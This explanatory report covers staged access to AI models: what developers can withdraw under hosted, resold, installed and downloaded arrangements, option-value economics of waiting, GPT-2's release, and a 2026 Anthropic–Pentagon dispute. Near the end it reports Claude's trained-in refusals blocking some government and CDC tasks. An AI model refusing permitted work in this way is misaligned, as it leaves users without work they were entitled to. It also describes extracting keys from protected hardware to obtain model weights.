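# Designing staged access to AI models so that it can still be withdrawn

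## What can and cannot be withdrawn once people have used a model

In staged access, a developer opens a new artificial intelligence (AI) model to a few users, watches what they do with it, and then decides whether to let in more. The method suits models that could help somebody do serious damage, for example by finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. If the developer learns something alarming, it can keep new users out or withdraw access it has already given. How much a withdrawal achieves depends largely on who has copies of the file containing the model's weights.

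That file contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer sets them through training, in which a computer makes predictions about a huge collection of text or other data and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the predictions. GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights in its largest version. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of publishing weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, and can use this to remove safeguards the developer built in.

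Under hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests and receive answers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but they never receive the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many arrangements lie between these two, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, distinguishes seven levels of access. Only one boundary matters much for withdrawal, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where the weights become public. Until then, a developer can change the model's filters, cancel a user's access or shut the model down, but it can do none of these things to copies that people have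 downloaded.

Under gated access, users apply and the provider approves or refuses them. Providers can gate either a hosted model or a download. If a provider later changes its mind about a user, it can cut off their access to a hosted model but can't take back a copy they have already downloaded.

### Three parts of exposure

Exposure is everything that a grant of access makes available to other people. It consists of continuing use of the model, the outputs and knowledge users have already obtained, and copies of the weights. An imaginary user, Ines, illustrates how these three parts differ. She is a security engineer at a firm that makes billing software for hospitals. In March, a developer approves her for gated, hosted access to a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in code.

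A user might send a model pieces of her firm's software for five weeks before the developer discovers that some users have been tricking the model into attacking systems that do not belong to them. If the developer then switches the model off for everybody, her next request returns an error message, and she can do nothing to continue using it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do to a running model: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model altogether. Anthropic, for example, suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

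Ines's laptop still holds the model's reports on her firm's code, and one of them includes a working attack program. She has forwarded that report to two colleagues and a contractor. She has also learned what kind of mistake to look for, and other firms' products probably contain it too. The developer can ask her to delete the files, and may have a contract that obliges her to, but it cannot check every inbox or make her forget. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that shared information is hard to control because the giver cannot take it back and the receiver can easily pass it on. Shevlane was writing about published code and models, but both reasons also apply to a model's answers. Some outputs do become less useful. The attack program will be of little use once Ines's firm has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the fix, but the method she learned will stay useful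 for longer.

Anyone who has saved enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model to behave like it, which is called distillation. A provider that never releases the model's weights may therefore still lose control of some of what the model can do. Shevlane proposes quotas on requests as one defence.

Now suppose the developer repairs the problem, reopens the model and, in September, publishes the weights. Ines downloads them to a server at her firm, and the contractor takes a copy home. In October the developer regrets the decision and deletes the download page. Both copies still work, and the developer does not know that the contractor exists. Websites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can also remove files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such removal as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a determined one can look for a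 copy posted elsewhere. Repairs are also harder to make once the weights are public. A developer that hosts its model can repair it for all users at once, while one that has published the weights has to rely on users to install the new version.

Someone who has a model's file may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. This stops many people from running the model, but it is a poor substitute for withdrawal because anyone with the file can rent the machines or wait for a smaller or cheaper version.

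If the developer had given the weights only to a few approved firms, it would at least know whom to ask for them back. But Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers gates on downloads unreliable as a technical control, since the developer cannot fully see whether an approved user shares a password or sends the file to a friend. The paper also describes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI was releasing in stages in 2022. The company had opened a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared.

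The order of steps therefore matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Some developers now host a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Staged release got its name before hosted models were common, and the term first meant something rather different. People still cite GPT-2 as the standard example, though its release is now old and the model is tiny by the standards of 2026.

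OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and the company feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI therefore kept the full model private for the time being and released a much smaller one to the public (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May the company named this method "staged release" and described it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the experiment, records how the company released the family's four models.

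| Month in 2019 | Size of the published model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A collection of outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

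Between releases, OpenAI and four outside research groups studied the larger versions. The outside groups worked under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI concluded that publishing the full model would add little to what was already public, which made the company more inclined to publish it.

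A centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and the model produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but the detector it published in November was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full model. OpenAI staff also monitored public forums for signs of abuse. They found people discussing misuse, most of whom understood little of the technology, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. As the report acknowledges, states and skilled criminal groups do not plan in public forums, so the monitoring could reveal little about them.

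Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, did publish theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The students released their weights between OpenAI's August release and its final one. They argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to reproduce, that their own success showed it was not, and that a public copy would help people trying to detect machine-written text. Their copy was not exact, since they had to rebuild the training data from an incomplete description, but it predicted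 text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

The nine months of GPT-2's staged release produced a detector for generated text, some useful studies and a long public argument about publishing. It is impossible to say whether the delay prevented any misuse, because nobody knows how much there would have been otherwise. OpenAI published the weights at every step, so it could not withdraw a model it had released and could only choose whether to publish the next size. In August it still said that a partner's findings, or abuse of the 774-million-parameter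 model, might change its plans for the full model, but neither would have allowed it to withdraw the smaller one.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane's *Structured Access* starts from this weakness. A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer who publishes the file gives people both, while a developer who hosts the model gives them only the use of the tool. The second arrangement is called structured access. It needs limits on who may use the model and for what, and further limits to stop users from escaping the first ones by modifying or reproducing the model. OpenAI provided an early example when it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to approved users through an API.

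GPT-2 does not meet this standard. Shevlane classes it as "selective disclosure", in which the developer publishes some information and holds back the rest. Under selective disclosure, any amount of information that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. A user could either get no replies or find substitute code online and get every kind of reply. Holding back the larger versions of GPT-2 was similarly crude, because the small versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

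Structured access leaves the developer in charge of who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane accepts that this is a problem and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Access could still be withdrawn, but the power to do so would move to them, or at least be shared with them.

In 2023 Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, described the wider range of release options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. As access becomes more open, control over misuse falls and outsiders are better able to examine the system. Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe access at a given moment. A developer can expand a small hosted trial into a large one and stop there, or continue to a public download,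 as Stability AI intended.

The term "staged release" stayed in use as the industry moved from publishing model files to hosting models as services. A forum post called *Staged release* notes that the term has no precise definition for models available only through an API. It may mean offering a weaker version first, admitting only a few users, or leaving out functions such as fine-tuning. The post is lukewarm about the idea, arguing that most new models improve only slightly on the last ones, but suggests that it will matter more once small improvements could make catastrophic misuse possible.

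Keeping access to a hosted model withdrawable while thousands of people use it, save its answers and ask for more than the provider first allowed them is largely a matter of design. The students at Brown raised the more awkward question of whether the power to withdraw protects anyone once similar weights are public. Ines's developer would have achieved little by shutting off its model in April if a rival's equivalent had been free to download since February. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, made it easier for several kinds of user to find an adequate substitute, and so shortened whatever advantage an American developer could gain by holding back. OpenAI had already expected in February 2019 that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only that few would do so at first and that there would be some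 time for discussion.

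## Working out what the power to withdraw is worth

Staged access makes most people wait for a model that may turn out to be harmless. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the developer can learn in the meantime and whether it will still be able to act on what it learns. Economists worked out how to weigh these considerations in the 1970s while studying land use.

### The option value of waiting

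Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now, or leave it standing and decide again in a few years. The owner knows what farming would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of its plants and one of them might yield a medicine. Once the trees are gone, the owner cannot bring the old forest back.

The usual way to decide is to multiply each possible value of the forest by its probability, add up the results, and clear the land if farming is worth more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that this method favours clearing too much, because it ignores that an owner who leaves the trees standing can choose later, with better information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis,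 gives an example in which an owner who waits can still get 140 by clearing the forest late. Keeping it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary, so the owner will keep it in the first case and clear it in the second.

Economists call the gain from being able to choose later the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives a formula for it, which in simplified notation is:

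option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

K is the later value of keeping the forest, C is the later value of clearing it, E means the average over everything that might happen, and max means the larger of two amounts. An owner who learns the facts before choosing gets E[max(K, C)], and one who must choose first gets max(E[K], E[C]). The difference is never negative, because an informed owner can always do what an uninformed one would have done. Fisher shows that the same formula gives the value of postponing a business investment, such as a factory whose product has an uncertain price. In both settings, postponing has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still change the decision.

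An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the option value is only one item in the comparison, so clearing the forest at once is still right if the early income is large enough. The option value may also be small. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

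The 1974 result concerns an all-or-nothing choice, but a developer can open a model gradually. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for caution also applies to many gradual choices, as long as information is worth more to people who have more freedom to act on it.

### An illustrative example

A developer could publish a new model's weights today, or host the model for a closed period and then decide whether to publish them. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The example assumes no competitor has a comparable model, because a competing model would reduce the harm that waiting can prevent.

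| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of open release | B | 100 |
| Harm of open release if the model proves dangerous | H | 400 |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | p | 0.1 |
| Benefit lost by waiting | c | 10 |
| Harm during the closed period if the model is dangerous | h | 20 |

Opening now brings the benefit for certain and the harm one time in ten:

B − pH = 100 − 40 = 60

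If the developer waits and opens the model only if it is safe, it gets the benefit nine times in ten. It also pays for the delay, and one time in ten there is some harm during the closed period:

(1 − p)B − c − ph = 90 − 10 − 2 = 78

Releasing a dangerous model would do 400 units of harm and 100 of good, so withholding it avoids a net loss of 300. Since the model turns out to be dangerous one time in ten, the power to withhold it is worth 30 units on average. Waiting loses 12 units during the closed period, which leaves it better than immediate release by 18.

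So far the example assumes that the closed period reveals every danger. Suppose it reveals only a share s of them, and the developer publishes the rest without knowing. Waiting is then worth

78 − 30(1 − s)

If the closed period reveals 60 percent of dangers, waiting is worth 66, which is still more than opening now. At 40 percent the two are equal, and below that the developer should open at once. If the closed period reveals nothing, waiting is worth 48, which is the 60 from opening now minus the 12 lost by staying closed.

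The result is also 48 if the developer finds every danger during the closed period but publishes anyway, perhaps because it has promised customers a release date. A developer that finds 60 percent of dangers and acts on half of what it finds stops only 30 percent of dangerous releases, which is too few to justify waiting. A stage that cannot change the decision is worth the delay only if defenders use the time to cut the harm of a dangerous release from 400 to below 280, with no help from anything the developer learned.

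If false alarms during the closed period lead the developer to permanently reject a share f of safe models, the value of waiting falls by another 90f. A false-alarm rate of 20 percent would bring it back down to 60, even if the developer detected every real danger. The loss is smaller if the developer can investigate an alarm and restore access to the model, as it can with a hosted one.

### How the answer depends on reversibility

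The example has one decision and one closed period, and it assumes that a trial will reveal something. Economic models of risky technologies cover how fast to expand and where the information comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Society learns only through the passage of time, since each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

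gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. If η is zero, the right-hand side disappears and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. All the caution in the model comes from irreversibility.

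With η above zero, the best path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. In one illustration, society initially puts the probability of disaster at 20 percent, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it if disaster struck. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. These times depend heavily on inputs that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are very uncertain.

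Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether society can learn by simply waiting. In his main two-period model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. What they learn in the first period guides the choice in the second.

To illustrate how much reversibility matters in this model, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The probability of harm is 35 percent, and we ignore interest. Without any chance to learn, nobody should adopt, because the average result is a loss of 0.05 per period. If adoption is reversible, everybody should adopt at once. The first period loses 0.05 on average but reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the second brings a benefit of 1 with a probability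 of 65 percent, for an expected total of 0.60. If adoption is irreversible, adopting fully at once loses 0.10 on average. The best plan is then to start at about 46 percent of full adoption and continue only if no harm appears, which is worth about 0.10.

Gans also considers learning that doesn't require adoption, which he calls "lab learning". He compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning more.

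| Where the information comes from | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Using the technology | More | Less for an optimist, more for a mild pessimist |
| Laboratory study or the passage of time | None | Less for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction for land. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil, but a biologist can study a forest's plants without cutting down the trees. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. If one well is enough, the need for information doesn't justify developing the whole coast. An AI developer choosing the size of a first stage also has to ask how much access is enough to learn what it needs to know.

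Hosted access is close to Gans's reversible case. Users keep what they have learned, but the developer can justify a much larger trial than it could if every step were permanent. Publishing the weights falls under the irreversible case.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose expansion nobody can reverse. Society learns about the technology both by using it and by waiting. The firm in charge cares less about harm, or gains more from success, than society does. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may expand by each date and revising the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may always expand more slowly than the cap allows. Because it is keener to expand than society is, it holds back only when it sees something worth waiting for, and society then gains from the wait too.

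Firms have their own reasons to keep options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can deploy AI fully, try it in a pilot or wait, and finds that faster expected progress can make full deployment less attractive than the alternatives. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, uses similar reasoning to explain why AI releases come as bursts of reversible patches and rarer changes that are harder to undo. In these models, the potential losses are to the firm's own investment or reputation.

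A developer may open access too early when much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose the developer in the worked example receives the whole benefit but bears only a quarter of any harm. Opening now is then worth 90 to the developer and waiting only 79.5, even if the closed period would reveal every danger. The developer will therefore open now, although waiting is better for society. It would prefer to wait only if it bore more than about 53 percent of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion about firms in general and suggest taxes on use, or a temporary ban in the sectors where the technology could do the most damage.

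### Unknown probabilities, lost benefits and harms of scale

Nobody knows the value of p for a new model, and a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. But the developer only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold. With the other numbers unchanged and perfect detection, waiting is the better choice if p is above about 3.6 percent. If the closed period reveals only 60 percent of dangers, the threshold rises to 6.25 percent. Someone who puts p at 8 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent can therefore agree to wait.

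This works less well for rare catastrophes. If p is 1 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if H is above 1,120, and there may be no good way to tell whether it is. The share s is also hard to estimate, because a developer cannot count the dangers it has missed. It could check how many of the known problems in earlier models were found during the closed period and how many only afterwards.

The OECD chapter argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, waiting can still be useful if it may reveal them, but is of no use if they will never be known. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit removes part of the difficulty, since the regulator doesn't need to know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The regulator still has to start with some probability that the technology is harmful.

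Delay can also harm people. If the developer had not yet admitted Ines, the engineer with the hospital billing software, her firm's flaw would have stayed open longer and an attacker might have found it first. That loss belongs in c, and it can be as irreversible as the harm from a release. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting for better science saves money that might be wasted but lets warming continue. In the worked example, c can rise from 10 to 28 before waiting stops being worthwhile, or to 16 if the closed period reveals only 60 percent of dangers.

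The weight given to these benefits can change which policy is best. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control is best in 31.5 percent of the combinations that give open release the smallest extra benefits, and in 6.5 percent of those that give it the largest. These percentages describe the chosen assumptions and are not probabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also assumes that the developer commits to a policy and its timing in advance, and treats irreversibility as a one-time loss. It therefore leaves out what a developer could gain by learning something during a closed period and changing its mind, which is the main reason to have such a period.

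The hardest objection to answer is that some harms appear only when very many people use a model. Gans argues that a laboratory can find direct effects but not those that arise as people change their behaviour. A summary of his work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. A trial with a few hundred approved engineers would reveal almost nothing about any of these, so s would be low and the trial would mostly cause delay. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this objection and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That seems right for a model that finds software flaws, because one careful tester can show what it can do, but doubtful for effects on schools.

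For harms of scale, the developer can make the hosted stage larger. If a small trial in the worked example reveals only 30 percent of dangers, waiting is worth 57, less than opening now. A much larger hosted trial might reveal 80 percent but do four times as much harm during the trial, raising h from 20 to 80. Waiting is then worth 66, more than with the small trial or from opening now. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, prefers small experiments to a pause and wants them run while people can still limit the damage, but how small they can be depends on the harm they are meant to detect.

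A large hosted trial can become hard to reverse even though the developer keeps the weights. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of irreversibility is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even if it turns out to harm learning. The developer could still switch the model off, but by then schools might have rebuilt their lessons around it, and pupils could turn to another model.

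## Choosing who holds the weights

A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off at any time. But many customers reach models through a cloud company, and some want a copy on their own machines. Ines's firm, for instance, might refuse to send its hospital software's code to anyone else's servers. Once other organisations hold the weights, the developer needs their cooperation to withdraw the model.

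### Ranking the levels of access

Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, proposed an early ranking of model access for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, are fully closed, publication of a paper, query access through an API, modular access through an API, gated download, download without a gate, and fully open. Brammer drew on six months of interviews, surveys and meetings with people from AI companies, think tanks and universities. Her report rates how six kinds of risk change from level to level, with some ratings based on the group's judgement where data was lacking. As in Solaiman's gradient, control weakens as access widens, and Brammer adds that enforcing rules and safeguards may eventually become impossible.

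The levels describe what a user receives, not who can withdraw it. One engineer may send questions to a model on the developer's servers while another sends the same questions to a copy in a government data centre. Both have query access, but the developer can cut off only the engineer who uses its own servers.

Rankings like this one tend to combine whether a developer has made a model available with whether people have the money, hardware and skills to use it. Solaiman and colleagues later separated these two questions. They also explained why a customer might want its own copy of a model. An API provider can change the model without notice, whereas a customer with its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes without depending on an outside company. Having that copy also means the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

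Tse and colleagues identify which safety procedures in an existing set assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. They focus on models that anyone can download, but checking whether the developer keeps these three powers is also a useful way to assess arrangements between fully closed and fully open release.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can switch the model off | How fast | What records exist | What remains afterwards |
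|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | At once | The developer's logs of requests and answers | Whatever users have saved |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company, as well as the developer | The cloud company, at the developer's request | As fast as the contract requires | The cloud company's logs, which the developer may not be able to see | Saved answers, and the cloud company's copy until it deletes it |
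| Installation on a customer's machines | The customer or its contractor | The customer or its contractor | As fast as the customer chooses | The customer's logs | Saved answers, and the installed copy until the customer deletes it |
| Download by approved users | Every approved user | Each user, for their own copy only | No common time | A list of approved users, but no record of what they do | Every copy, including any that users have passed on |
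| Public download | Anyone who wants them | Each holder, for their own copy only | Never, for all copies | At most a count of downloads | Every copy |

The developer has all three powers when the model runs on its own servers. Blocking an account does not always stop the person behind it, because criminals steal customers' API keys and customers sometimes leak them by accident. But the developer can check its logs to see what the account did. It can also add a hidden mark to the model's output so that others can recognise the output later, though someone who runs their own copy can leave the mark out.

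When a developer sells access to its model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the weights may be outside the developer's reach, even if customers notice little difference from buying directly. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, has worked by copying each model into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. Under that design, the developer cannot see customers' questions or the model's answers. This protects customers' secrets, but the developer has to rely on the cloud company to find misuse.

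A developer that plans to sell through a cloud company needs to settle the terms of a withdrawal in the contract. The contract should name the people who can order a shutdown and set a deadline in hours. It should also specify who keeps the logs, when the developer may see them, and when the cloud company must delete its copy of the model. If there are several resellers, the model is fully withdrawn only when all of them have acted. A user the developer has banned may also be able to open an account with a reseller the same day, unless the companies tell one another whom they have banned.

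### Claude on government systems

A developer that installs a model on a customer's machines can no longer shut it off, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed. Companies rarely publish the details of such installations, but lawsuits forced both sides to describe this one.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using a version called Claude Gov on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could choose and attack targets by themselves. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

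On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memo, arguing that the company could try to disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. In court the government added that Anthropic might also alter the model before an operation, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

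Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon used them. The fullest public account of the technical facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic's role was limited to supplying the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

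Michael had also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The evidence showed that a model does not change once installed. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The Department and the cloud providers test each new version before anyone may use it. A developer in this position cannot force a repair or a shutdown on its customer.

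Anthropic also had no access to the records. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's more limited monitor gave each request a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the requests. The two prohibitions that had started the quarrel were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

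By August the government had largely dropped the argument about remote access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The judge rejected this too. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation was arbitrary.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under a different statute. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the Department's decision to exclude Claude. The majority gave weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation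 abroad had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Two of the judges had raised this kind of worry at the hearing in May, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

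Both rulings are consistent with the same technical facts. Before handing over a model for a customer to install, a developer can train it to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals go with the copy. They are imprecise, because the developer has to choose them before it knows how the customer will use the model. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

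The customer can switch the model off whenever it wants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies did so at different speeds after the president's order. The government's personnel office announced an immediate block, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to take Anthropic's products off their systems, and Hegseth wanted the company to keep supplying its services during the transition. If Anthropic had discovered a serious danger in Claude Gov, it could only have warned the Pentagon and asked it to act quickly.

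### Why gated download is weak

An installed copy at least has one known holder. A gated download has many, any of whom can pass it on.

Meta tried this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights under a licence for non-commercial research and considered applications case by case from universities, governments, civil society organisations and industrial laboratories. Brammer notes that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. People shared them as torrents, which let everyone who downloads a file also supply pieces of it to others. There is no central copy to delete, so Meta could not have undone the leak by taking down a single page.

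Better vetting can make each user less likely to leak the file, but the risk still grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved user has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in the first year, whether through malice, carelessness or a burglar in their network, and that these chances are independent. With *n* users, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each user independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent for 10 users, 63 percent for 100 and more than 99 percent for 500. Hosting the model reduces this risk, because a careless user can expose an account but not the weights, and the provider can then close the account. Developers who do share the weights can make small changes to each copy to trace a leak to its source. That may make users more careful, but it does not let the developer recover a leaked file.

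A gated download is reasonable if the developer would accept the file becoming public and only wants to know who its first users are. It is a poor choice for a stage meant to find out whether the model is safe to publish, because the weights may be public before the developer has an answer.

A developer that offers its model's weights for public download gives up all three powers from the start. Licence terms may prohibit certain uses but cannot stop anyone from running the file. Tse and colleagues conclude that because the developer of an open-weight model will have few ways to limit the damage later, it should act on weaker warning signs in its tests than a developer that hosts its model.

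### Handing over the weights but keeping a switch

Engineers have looked for ways to put a model on a customer's machine and still be able to turn it off. Ordinary encryption is not enough, because the machine must decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Whoever controls an ordinary machine can then copy the decrypted weights from its memory.

#### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

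Some recent processors offer confidential computing, which sets aside an area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, even with full control of the operating system. If Ines's firm had such a machine, the developer would send it an encrypted copy of the model. The processor would sign a report on the hardware and the software running in the protected area, using a secret key the manufacturer had built into the chip. The developer would check the report and send back a decryption key that only the protected area could use. The model would run there, and Ines could send it requests but could not copy the weights. To withdraw the model, the developer would refuse to supply the key the next time the machine started.

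This requires processors that offer the protected mode, a service that checks reports and issues keys, and software with no hidden way to get the weights out. The processors account for most of the expense, but a customer needs them anyway to run a large model itself. Nvidia's H200, for example, already offers the mode. Using it slows the machine somewhat, because data passing between its parts has to be encrypted. In 2024 benchmarks on the similar H100, the slowdown was below 7 percent for most requests to a language model.

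Protected hardware is vulnerable because the customer keeps the machine in its own building. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments with a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. With a stolen key, an attacker can fake the proof that a machine is protected and persuade the developer to send the decryption key to an unprotected one. Protected hardware therefore suits a customer who might be careless with the weights but doesn't want to steal them. It is much less reliable against a determined thief, and a single successful theft would produce an unencrypted copy of the weights that the developer could not withdraw.

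Cloud companies rent out this hardware, mainly to customers who want to keep their data secret from the cloud company. Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring its Gemini models to customers' own data centres on Nvidia machines with this protection. The companies advertised privacy for the customer and protection against tampering or theft for the model's owner. Remote shutdown would be a further step, and there is little public evidence that any leading developer relies on it for models on customers' machines. Claude Gov, the best-documented installation, had no remote shutdown.

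#### Expiring keys

A protected machine that already has its key can keep running the model until somebody restarts it. A developer can prevent this by issuing keys that expire, so that the machine must get a new one every day or week. If the developer stops renewing them, the software erases the key and the decrypted weights when the current key expires.

The developer then has to choose how long each key should last. With a seven-day key, Ines's firm could keep using a withdrawn model for up to a week. A one-hour key would make withdrawal much faster, but the model would also stop if the internet connection or the developer's key service failed for more than an hour. On a secure network with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry in each new key by hand, so the keys would probably need to last for weeks.

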